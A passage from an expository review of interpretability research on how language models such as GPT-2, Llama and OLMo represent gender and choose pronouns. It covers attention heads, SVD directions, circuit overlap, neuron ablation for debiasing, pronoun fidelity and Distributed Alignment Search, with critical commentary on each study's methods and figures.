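Chintam and colleagues attribute this difference to the datasets. The WinoBias sentences test how a model interprets a pronoun and the profession prompts test which pronoun it chooses, so the difference is some evidence that GPT-2 uses different heads for the two tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the interventions differed too. The 2020 study altered the attention weights at the pronoun, while the 2023 study replaced the heads' outputs at the last token.

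Chintam and colleagues retrained only the heads they had found, using text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, which contrasts more and less stereotypical sentences, retraining the heads selected by their own method lowered the share of stereotypical preferences from 58% to 55%. Retraining random heads did not help. But on WinoBias sentences, retraining the selected heads improved the score by only about 1%, which was not statistically significant. Heads that matter for choosing a pronoun after "nurse" seem to matter less when a sentence contains two people and a pronoun.

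### Splitting a head's output into directions

An attention head can carry much other information besides gender, so finding the head doesn't isolate the gender signal. *Beyond Components*, from November 2025, looks inside the heads of GPT-2 small. It uses the same kind of tag question as Mathwin and colleagues, with one named person in each prompt.

A head's output is the weighted average $\nu$ of the vectors it attends to, multiplied by a fixed matrix (the value and output matrices combined, with an extra row for constant terms). A standard operation from linear algebra, singular value decomposition, splits any such matrix into simpler pieces. The head's output then becomes

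$$\text{output} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(\nu \cdot u_k)\,v_k$$

Each piece $k$ has a direction $u_k$ that it reads from, a direction $v_k$ that it writes to, and a strength $\sigma_k$. All three are fixed after training. Only the number $\nu \cdot u_k$, which I will call the reading, depends on the prompt.

To see what a piece does, one can multiply $v_k$ by the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, which shows the words it favours. These are three of the pieces, with the average reading for prompts about men and about women:

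| Head and piece | Words it favours | Reading, "he" prompts | Reading, "she" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9, piece 0 | her, she, herself | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| 9.7, piece 1 | his, he, himself | +0.12 | −0.45 |
| 11.7, piece 0 | herself, her, hers | +0.76 | +0.77 |

A negative reading makes the listed words less likely, so the first two pieces help the model choose between "he" and "she". The third responds almost identically to men and women, although it is by far the strongest of the three and its clearly feminine vocabulary alone would have suggested that it was important for the task.

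*Beyond Components* separates useful pieces from useless ones by learning a mask, which gives every piece a weight between 0 and 1. The training rewards masks that preserve the model's predictions while keeping few pieces. The mask gave the third piece a weight of nearly zero. With about 97% of the pieces masked out, the model chose the right pronoun in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the intact model.

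### Reversing the pronoun

The intervention exchanges the readings for men and women:

1. Average each gender-related piece's reading over the "he" prompts and over the "she" prompts.
2. For a given prompt, subtract the actual reading from the average for the opposite gender.
3. Multiply the difference by $\sigma_k$, by $v_k$ and by an amplification factor, then add up the results for all the pieces.
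4. Add this sum to the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer.

The study used 150 "he" prompts and 156 "she" prompts. In this table, the logit difference is the correct pronoun's logit minus the other pronoun's, so a negative value means the wrong pronoun has the higher logit. The percentages cover only prompts on which the model originally predicted the correct pronoun.

| Amplification | "He" prompts: logit difference | Changed to "she" | "She" prompts: logit difference | Changed to "he" |
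|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +2.53 | – | +2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | +1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

Without amplification, the swap changed most "he" answers to "she" but hardly any "she" answers to "he". Reversing every answer in both directions required amplifying the swap by a factor of 5.

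If these pieces carried the whole gender signal, exchanging their readings without amplification should make a "he" prompt look like a "she" prompt, moving the logit difference from +2.53 to about −2.84. The exchange produced roughly 68% of that change on the "he" prompts and 34% of the corresponding change on the "she" prompts. So a substantial part of the signal must reach the output by other routes, perhaps through the MLPs or through heads whose pieces the mask left out.

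The intervention adds a vector that favours "she" immediately before the model computes its logits, so amplifying it enough will almost certainly produce "she". A factor of 5 also pushes the readings well beyond their normal range. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can control the pronoun, but only the unamplified swap gives much evidence of how far the model relies on them.

### Separating "woman" from "nurse"

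The names in those prompts offered only one kind of cue. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, compared several. They built a benchmark of 91,490 prompts and used a sample of 6,992 to study Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. Some prompts ask for a pronoun and others for a different gendered word:

| Cue | Pronoun prompt | Gender prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Mary is nice, isn't | Mary identifies as |
| Lexical gender | The sister is nice, isn't | The sister identifies as |
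| Stereotype | The nurse is nice, isn't | The nurse identifies as |

The stereotyped subjects include 40 occupations and a range of adjectives, as in "the nurturing person". Veloso and Schütze call names and lexical nouns "factual" cues, but acknowledge that inferring someone's gender from a name can be wrong.

They then looked for a circuit for each type of prompt. In models of this size, a circuit is a selection from more than a million connections, or edges, between heads and MLPs. Patching every edge separately would take more than a million runs, so they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates all the effects from a few runs. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

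$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ is the original prompt, represented by its token vectors, and $z'$ is an altered prompt, for example with "man" in place of "sister". The first factor is the difference between $u$'s outputs on the two prompts. The second is a gradient, which measures how much the model's performance $L$ changes when the input to $v$ changes slightly. EAP-IG averages this gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts. Veloso and Schütze used $m = 5$.

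An invented example shows why the averaging helps. Suppose an edge carries a signal of 4 for "sister" and 0 for "man", and $L$ equals the signal up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. Replacing the "sister" signal with the "man" signal then lowers $L$ by 1. But $L$ is flat at the original prompt, so a single gradient measured there is zero and would make the edge seem irrelevant. The five blends have signals of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 1 for the first and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is $(0 - 4) \times 0.2 = -0.8$, close to the true value of −1.

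The scores are only estimates, so Veloso and Schütze also tested the circuits. They added edges in order of score, highest first, until the circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's performance with all other edges replaced.

### How far the circuits overlap

They compared circuits in two ways. The first is the number of nodes or edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The second is cross-task faithfulness, the share of the model's performance on one type of prompt that the circuit for another type recovers. For pronoun prediction, the results were:

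| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared nodes, lexical and stereotype circuits | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Shared edges, lexical and stereotype circuits | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Lexical prompts, lexical circuit | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Lexical prompts, stereotype circuit | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Stereotype prompts, stereotype circuit | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| Stereotype prompts, lexical circuit | 0.75 | 0.91 |

An edge overlap of 0.46 is higher than it may look, because two circuits of the same size would share 63% of their edges. Measured by faithfulness, Llama's circuit for "nurse" handled words like "sister" about as well as the circuit EAP-IG found for those words, but the circuit for words like "sister" recovered only 75% of the performance on stereotypes. Some of this asymmetry may be due to a difference in size, since a larger circuit tends to transfer better.

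Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are "severely entangled". The faithfulness scores fit this conclusion, but Llama's circuits for the two do differ. The circuits for the various factual cues shared 57% to 67% of their edges with one another, but only 40% to 46% with the stereotype circuit. This distinction was much weaker in OLMo. The kind of answer also affected the overlap more than the kind of cue did. In Llama, the circuits for predicting a pronoun and a gender word from the same lexical nouns shared only 14% of their edges.

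The choice of altered prompts probably increased the overlap. To find the stereotype circuit, Veloso and Schütze replaced words like "nurse" with "man", or with another lexically masculine noun if the number of tokens didn't match. They made the same kind of replacement for lexical nouns. Both comparisons include the model's response to lexical gender, so some of the components that handle "man" should appear in both circuits. The profession experiments on GPT-2 have the same weakness. Replacing "nurse" with "plumber" would avoid this problem by comparing one stereotype with another, although the circuits might still overlap.

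### Removing neurons to reduce bias

If stereotypes depended on a few dedicated neurons, deleting those neurons would be an easy way to make a model less biased, and several research groups have reported success with this approach. Veloso and Schütze tested what else the deletion removes. By "neurons" they mean the hidden units of the MLPs, unlike the 2020 study. To estimate how much each neuron contributes to gender predictions from stereotypes, they raised it from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the gradients. They then zeroed the neurons that contributed most.

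The next table shows how often the models preferred the expected answer over the opposite gender and over a neutral word ("they" or "person"). It includes a variant in which the neurons are set to their average value instead of zero.

| Model and treatment of the top 50 neurons | Stereotype prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, intact | 78.8% | 100% |
| Llama, set to zero | 52.5% | 89.6% |
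| Llama, set to average | 68.8% | 98.9% |
| OLMo, intact | 77.5% | 98.9% |
| OLMo, set to zero | 66.3% | 93.4% |
| OLMo, set to average | 61.3% | 73.1% |

Lower numbers are better in the first column but not in the second. Setting 50 neurons to zero made Llama much less likely to follow stereotypes, but Llama also got about one in ten factual prompts wrong, whereas it had gotten them all right before. Doing the same to 50 random neurons had no significant effect.

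How much factual gender knowledge a model loses depends on the ablation method. When activations were replaced with average values, Llama lost almost none of this knowledge and still became less stereotypical, while OLMo lost far more than it did with zeros. Ablation is therefore unreliable, because the same procedure can be fairly harmless in one model and destructive in another. But these results don't show that a given reduction in bias always causes the same loss of factual gender knowledge.

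A further test provides better evidence that the cues share neurons. Veloso and Schütze removed only neurons that ranked highly for stereotypes and for none of the other prompt types. In Llama, removing the top 50 of these changed no preferences on either kind of prompt. This suggests that the neurons whose removal reduced the stereotypes were largely ones that the model also used for factual gender. However, the shared neurons may simply have been the most influential ones for every task, in which case removing the others would have had little effect anyway.

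Retraining attention heads may do less damage than ablating them. When Chintam and colleagues retrained selected heads in GPT-2 small, its accuracy on a test of gender agreement stayed about the same, though it got worse at predicting text in general. The studies of the two methods used different models and tests, so we can't tell from them which method is better.

### How a bias benchmark can hide the damage

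If a benchmark contains only sentences about nurses, plumbers and the like, and scores a model by how seldom it gives the stereotypical answer, then ablation that weakens the link between "nurse" and "she" will improve the score, but so will ablation that weakens every link between a noun and a pronoun. The benchmark can't distinguish the two because it has no sentences with nouns like "widow", which refers to a woman by definition.

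This happened with StereoSet, a widely used benchmark that offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion for each sentence. After Veloso and Schütze set the top 50 neurons to zero, Llama's preference for the stereotypical completion fell from 65.4% to 60.6%. On DiFair, a benchmark that includes sentences with and without gender cues, the gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine words fell from 6.5 to 2.2 percentage points in the neutral sentences, which is desirable. But it also fell from 45.6 to 15.3 points in sentences that specified a gender.

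A lower bias score may not mean that the model is more balanced between men and women. On the stereotype prompts, zeroing the neurons made Llama choose the opposite gender slightly less often, 17.5% of the time instead of 21.3%. The whole decline in stereotypical answers came from a rise in the neutral "they", from 0% to 30%. This rise might be welcome if it reflected appropriate use of "they", but deleting neurons can also make a model predict fewer pronouns. In OLMo, deleting just five neurons reduced the number of personal pronouns among the model's top ten predictions on the stereotype prompts from 308 to 130. Verbs rose from 232 to 344, although a verb is ungrammatical after "The nurse is nice, isn't". Some of the neurons seem to help the model produce pronouns of any kind, so deleting them can reduce stereotyped pronouns simply by reducing all pronouns.

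### One output direction for several cues

The two recent studies seem to conflict, but both can be true because their results concern different things. *Beyond Components* finds a small set of directions that control "he" and "she", which suggests a separable gender signal. Veloso and Schütze find that the model's handling of gender is hard to separate into parts.

A direction that favours "she" responds to a single number, its reading. "Mary", "widow" and "nurse" could all raise that number. Suppose the reading is the sum of a lexical part and a stereotypical part:

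$$a = a_{\text{lexical}} + a_{\text{stereotype}}$$

Replacing $a$ changes the pronoun whatever the two parts were, and it works equally well whether they come from separate circuits or the same one. To remove only the stereotype, an experimenter would have to intervene earlier, where the parts are still distinct, if such a place exists.

Evidence from individual neurons gives some support for this account. Veloso and Schütze identified a neuron in OLMo's last layer whose output direction separates "she", "her" and "woman" from words like "spokesman". It was among the important neurons for predicting pronouns from names, lexical nouns, phrases such as "female person", and stereotypes. A neuron this close to the output can help predict the pronoun from any of these cues without distinguishing between them.

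One could test the account by measuring the GPT-2 directions on prompts such as "The widow is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't". If both raise the reading for "she", gendered nouns and stereotypes share a direction. A prompt about "the male nurse" would show how the model combines conflicting cues. If the reading for "she" stayed low, the model would have resolved the conflict before the point of measurement, and a search for the stereotype should focus on earlier layers.

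### Gender without an antecedent

Neither study shows that the model has identified whom the pronoun refers to. Each prompt mentions only one person, so the model can choose the pronoun from gender alone, as it could with Mary and Mark. *Beyond Components* calls its task pronoun resolution, but its prompts never require the model to choose between antecedents.

Tag questions could be a harder test, because the pronoun has to match the subject of the sentence. "Mary is helping David, isn't" calls for "she", while "David is helping Mary, isn't" calls for "he". The two prompts contain the same words, so a model that only added up the gender of the names would do no better than chance on the pair. If swapping the values along the gender directions between these prompts reversed the pronoun, those values must depend on which name is the subject. They might still encode only the subject's gender,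 and the model could have identified the subject by its position at the start of the sentence.

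## Reusing the right pronoun when two people are mentioned

When a text mentions only one person, a model can choose a pronoun from that person's apparent gender, but a second person makes the choice harder. An example is "The technician said they were tired. The customer was cheerful because she had slept well. The technician hoped that ___ could finish the repair." The right pronoun is "they", because the first sentence uses it for the technician. A model would choose "he" if it relied on the stereotype of technicians as men, or "she" if it repeated the last pronoun it had read.

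Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) named this task pronoun fidelity in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*. It is a form of pronoun selection that also involves some interpretation, since the model has to connect the first "they" with the technician before it can reuse the pronoun. That step is easy here because the pronoun follows its antecedent within one sentence, and the last sentence repeats the word "technician", so the model never has to identify the technician from a pronoun.

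### Behaviour on the RUFF dataset

Gautam and colleagues built RUFF, a dataset of over five million texts about people in 60 occupations. Each text introduces someone with a pronoun, then has up to five "distractor" sentences about a second person with a different pronoun, and ends with a sentence about the person introduced first, with the pronoun missing. The pronouns are "he", "she", singular "they" and the newer gender-neutral "xe". Two people each filled in 600 of the missing pronouns and got 99.8% right.

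The study tested 37 models and variants. With no distractors, the best scored 95%, compared with 25% for guessing. A single distractor sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Further distractors kept lowering the accuracy of left-to-right models, and the largest Llama 2 model scored 37% with five distractors. Models that read in both directions did worst with one distractor and partly recovered as more were added. MosaicBERT, a variant of BERT, still scored 87% with five.

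To classify the errors, Gautam and colleagues recorded each model's default, the pronoun it chose when it saw the last sentence alone. A wrong answer could match this default or the other person's pronoun. In left-to-right models, the share of errors that repeated the other person's pronoun rose with each distractor and levelled off just below 85%. Models that read in both directions chose their default more often.

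These results cover only the models' answers, so we can't tell from a wrong "she" whether the model lost the link between the technician and "they" or kept it but was influenced more by something else. Correct answers are ambiguous too, because the first pronoun in a RUFF text is always the correct one, as Gautam and colleagues point out. A model could therefore get a perfect score by repeating that pronoun, without linking pronouns to people.

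Training in step-by-step reasoning helps somewhat. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six open models with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked solutions, mostly to math, code and logic problems. On six datasets, three for pronoun interpretation and three for pronoun fidelity, accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms. Accuracy on fidelity remained about 20 points lower than on interpretation. Most models still did only slightly better than chance on the datasets with two candidates, including RUFF with one distractor.

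Some of the improvement came from learning to follow instructions. The only model that already had instruction training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, got worse at RUFF without distractors. In the Qwen models, ordinary instruction training improved pronoun fidelity more than DeepSeek's training did. The models in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

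### Distributed Alignment Search

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the causes of these errors inside the model. They turned the three possible answers about the technician into three hypotheses:

- **Group binding:** the model stores the technician and the stated pronoun as a unit, and retrieves that unit when the technician comes up again.
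- **Recency:** the model copies the last pronoun in the text.
- **Stereotype:** the model uses an association between the occupation and a pronoun that it learned in training.

All three signals could be in the same vector, so replacing the whole vector wouldn't separate them. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) searches for the directions within a vector that carry one variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis, in which the experimenter re-expresses the vector in new coordinates and then patches some of those coordinates.

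*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows why the coordinates matter, using a network that should output "true" only when both its inputs are 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of its two hidden units, so each unit holds a mixture of both inputs. It outputs "true" if the two values add up to more than 1.8.

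The base input is (0, 1), with hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input is (1, 1), with hidden values (0.60, 1.28). Transferring the first input from source to base should give (1, 1) and the answer "true". But copying the first hidden unit gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still answers "false". If the experimenter first rotates both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, this recovers the original inputs. Copying the first coordinate and rotating forward then gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the network answers "true".

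In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. State the hypothesis as a small algorithm with a named variable, such as the pronoun bound to the technician.
2. Run the model on a base text and a source text, and save the vector at one layer and position from each.
3. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix $R$, replace some coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, and rotate back.
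4. Let the model finish the base run with this vector, and compare its answer with the one the algorithm predicts when its variable takes the source value.
5. Adjust $R$ to make the two agree more often, leaving the model itself unchanged. Repeat over many pairs.

Writing $m$ for a mask that is 1 for the coordinates taken from the source and 0 for the rest, the patched vector is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = R^{-1}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m \odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

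where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs in which the model gives the predicted answer. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network.

In ordinary DAS the experimenter has to choose how many coordinates to replace. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number too. The mask for coordinate $i$ is

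$$m_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{i-c_1}{\beta}\right)\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{c_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

The boundaries $c_1$ and $c_2$ are learnable, and $\beta$ controls how sharp they are. Early in training $\beta$ is large, so every coordinate is a blend of base and source. As $\beta$ shrinks, the mask approaches 1 between the boundaries and 0 outside them. Trinley and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 50 to 0.1.

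### Three datasets to separate the hypotheses

Trinley and colleagues made three diagnostic sets from RUFF, each with 14,400 pairs of base and source texts. In each set, two hypotheses predict the same pronoun and the third predicts a different one. This table gives the published example for each set, all about a technician whose stereotyped pronoun is "he". The last three columns give the pronoun that each hypothesis predicts for the source text, according to the paper.

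| Set | Base: technician, customer | Source: technician | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolates stereotype | they, she | she | she | she | he |
| Isolates recency | they, she | he | he | she | he |
| Isolates binding | they, he | she | she | he | he |

If a patch in the third set makes the model answer "she", the patch must have transferred something about the pronoun in the source, because neither recency nor stereotype predicts that answer.

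The recency column is puzzling. The source texts in these examples never mention the customer, and their only pronoun is the technician's, yet the paper lists a different one under recency in the second and third rows. All three recency labels match the customer's pronoun in the base text. If that is intended, the recency label is an answer the model might have given without any patch. The same is true of the stereotype label, since the technician's stereotyped pronoun is "he" in both texts. A patch that did nothing would then count as a success whenever the model was already repeating the last pronoun or following the stereotype.

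Another passage suggests a different scoring rule, in which binding and recency both count as successful if the model gives the pronoun stated in the source, so the scores wouldn't distinguish between them. Under either reading, scoring the unpatched base runs against the same labels would be a useful control, because any match there can't be due to the patch.

### Which hypotheses the models fit

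The study covers ten instruction-trained models, scored by which of "he", "she" and "they" they find most probable. Guessing would give 33%. DAS is expensive, so Trinley and colleagues applied it only to the six smallest. They trained it at a range of layers, always at the final position of the prompt, and kept the best layer for each hypothesis:

| Model | Accuracy, no distractor | Accuracy, one distractor | IIA, binding | IIA, recency | IIA, stereotype |
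|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2% | 51.2% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 55.4% | 42.8% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.6% | 46.0% | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71.4% | 63.6% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.6% | 80.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4% | 43.2% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The four larger models scored 85% to 94% without a distractor and 49% to 82% with one. For some models, these averages combine very different accuracies for different pronouns. With a distractor, Qwen2.5-7B was right 90.5% of the time when the answer was "he" but only 3.7% when it was "they". Llama-3.1-8B was right 97% of the time for "they" but only 24% for "she".

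Trinley and colleagues conclude that every model contains all three mechanisms and that none dominates. The search used a mixture of the three sets, so a hypothesis could score well just because it often agreed with another. The researchers therefore trained DAS again on each set separately. The hypothesis that a set isolates got the highest score in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and set. One exception was Gemma-2-9B on the set that isolates stereotype, where stereotype scored 0.60 and recency scored 1.00.

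They also froze the rotations and tested each one on all three sets to see whether the subspaces were distinct. Scores for the binding and stereotype rotations differed by only 0.08 on average over the 18 comparisons, while scores for recency and binding differed by 0.33. In Qwen2.5-7B, the binding and stereotype rotations scored 0.32 and 0.39 on the recency set, while the recency rotation scored 0.90. Trinley and colleagues infer that binding and stereotype occupy overlapping subspaces and that recency is separate.

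An overlap would be consistent with *GKnow*, in which Veloso and Schütze found that the circuits for stereotyped and factual gender shared many components. But similar scores are only indirect evidence of overlap, because two different subspaces can produce the same answers. Measuring the angles between the subspaces would be more direct. The same results also count against the binding hypothesis. On the set that isolates binding, the binding rotation scored highest in none of the six models, while recency scored highest in four and stereotype in two.

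The evidence that the mechanisms sit at different depths is weaker than the paper suggests, partly because the layers it reports for OLMo-2-7B conflict. The table of search results lists layer 14 for binding, 14 for stereotype and 16 for recency. In the same order, the text beside it gives 8, 0 and 6, and the table for the frozen rotations gives 8, 6 and 0. In the search results, only OLMo-2-1B has a different best layer for each mechanism, and in Llama-3.1-8B all three are at layer 8.

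The layer also affects how to interpret a score. The final token of the prompt is the same in every text, so its vector can differ between the base and source only after attention has brought in information from earlier words. In the table of frozen rotations, the recency rotation for OLMo-2-7B is at layer 0, where this process has barely begun, yet it scored 0.74 on the recency set. Perhaps one layer of attention is enough, but we would also expect such a score if patches that change nothing can count as successes.

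### The mixture model

If no single hypothesis explains a model's answers, a combination might. Trinley and colleagues gave each pronoun $a$ the score

$$w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a=g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=s\}$$

where $g$, $r$ and $s$ are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict. A softmax then gives the probabilities, as in the formula that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to combine positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval. The data came from patching the whole vector at the selected layer, without a learned rotation, so the fit is not a test of the subspaces that DAS found.

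The next table gives the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all ten models.

| Model | All three | Without binding | Binding alone | Recency alone | Stereotype alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.932 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.889 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
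| OLMo-2-7B | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.928 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.946 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.898 | 0.926 | 0.915 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.856 | 0.870 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.864 | 0.935 | 0.947 |

The paper reports the first column as explaining 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour. Like the 95% reported by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, these figures are not the share of answers that the formula gets right. Removing binding lowers the score by at most 0.024, and often not at all, so Trinley and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on recency and stereotype.

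I don't think the scores support that conclusion very strongly, because almost any formula does well on this measure. Binding alone scores between 0.70 and 0.98. With only three pronouns, even an uninformative prediction is close to the model's actual probabilities. For example, if a model gives its preferred pronoun 80% and the other two 10% each, a formula that always gives every pronoun one third would score about 0.83.

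OLMo-2-1B is the clearest case. Given the final sentence without context, it preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse and receptionist. If the mixture used these preferences as the model's stereotypes, "stereotype alone" makes the same prediction for every text. That constant prediction scores 0.991. This model's "stereotype" in the paper is just a preference for "he", unrelated to the occupation.

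The formula also favours recency and stereotype because it gives each of them a separate weight for every pronoun, but gives binding only one weight. The extra weights can capture a model's general tendency to produce "he" or "they", which binding's single weight can't. A fairer comparison would add a separate term for each pronoun to capture that tendency, then measure how much each hypothesis improves the fit.

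In OLMo-2-13B, removing the binding term from the formula raises the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. Trinley and colleagues interpret this as binding adding noise, but it isn't evidence that binding interferes with anything inside the model. The smaller formula is the full one with $w_G$ set to zero, so a properly fitted full formula can't do worse on the data used to fit it. The full formula's lower score must come from incomplete fitting or from testing on other data.

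### Copying a concept or copying a token

Trinley and colleagues examined attention heads to find the components that move the pronoun to the end of the text, which DAS doesn't identify. Earlier work had found that heads copy text in two ways. Token-level copying reproduces the exact token, while concept-level copying transfers the meaning of a whole word, which is useful for translation. Trinley and colleagues proposed that binding and stereotype use concept-level copying, because both retrieve a pronoun that goes with an occupation, and that recency uses token-level copying.

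To find the heads, they used pairs of texts that differ only in whether the technician or the customer comes first. They patched each head's output at the last position from one order into the other and measured the change in the probability of a chosen pronoun. They then set the highest-ranked heads to zero, one after another, on 50 new texts per route:

| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy | Token heads removed | Accuracy |
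|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |

Two of the published differences don't match these accuracies. The paper lists a gain of 0.40 for the token heads in Llama-3.1-8B, where the accuracies give 0.28, and a loss of 0.36 in OLMo-2-7B, where they give 0.26.

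The concept-level result is the strongest in the study. Removing 11 heads from OLMo-2-1B nearly eliminated correct answers, while removing 11 random heads lowered accuracy by only 0.07. In these texts the technician comes first and the customer's pronoun is the most recent, so the model needs these heads to choose the technician's pronoun over a later one. This doesn't establish that the heads retrieve a bound pair, since removing heads that copied the first pronoun in the text would have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the model uses them to apply stereotypes, because the technician's pronoun in the published example is "he", which both binding and stereotype predict.

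Llama-3.1-8B got all of these texts right before the ablation, compared with 51% of the RUFF texts with one distractor. So either the 50 texts or the scoring method must have been unusually easy for it.

The token-level results are harder to interpret. Trinley and colleagues describe this route as spread over many heads, but removing a single head in Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by 44 points. They take the improvements in Qwen and Llama as evidence of competition, in which removing the heads that repeat the latest pronoun lets the model choose the right one. That would make sense if the latest pronoun were wrong. In the published example, however, the customer comes first and the technician second, so the technician's pronoun is both the latest and the correct one, and removing a head that repeats it shouldn't raise accuracy. The head in Qwen clearly matters, but it may not work by repeating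 the latest pronoun. One could test this by removing the head and running the model on both versions of each text. If the head repeats the latest pronoun, accuracy should rise when the customer comes second and fall when the customer comes first.

### Can a learned rotation find something the model doesn't use?

DAS adjusts the numbers in a rotation matrix until the patched model behaves as the hypothesis predicts. For a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the size Wu and colleagues studied, the matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. With that much flexibility, a high score might come more from this search than from how the model normally works.

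*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. Given a number $x$, the network stores $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs the third unit plus twice the second, so the output is $x$. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first also stores $x$ but has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, though changing it would change the output.

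Next, we patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally, with 1 as the base input and 3 as the source. Their vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). They differ by 2 in the first unit, and the patch splits that difference equally between the first two units, producing (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3. The patch succeeds completely by the usual standard, although it works through a unit that is never active in a normal run.

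The paper found the same problem in GPT-2 small, in sentences about Mary and John. Replacing the activation along a direction that DAS found in the layer 8 MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but replacing the MLP's entire activation increased that preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, its effect dropped to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream after the same layer had an effect of 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference, and kept most of its effect (127.5%) after a similar removal.

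Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The toy network partly supports their first point. As Makelov et al. note, rotating its hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal, so the distinction there depends on how the network is described. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components, so Makelov et al. still regard the distinction as meaningful.

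This objection has less force for pronoun fidelity because Trinley and colleagues patched the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it, so a patch is less likely to open a route that the model doesn't normally use. The restriction to rotations also helps, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted transformations can match any network to any algorithm. A DAS result is therefore informative only if we assume that models encode variables in roughly linear form.

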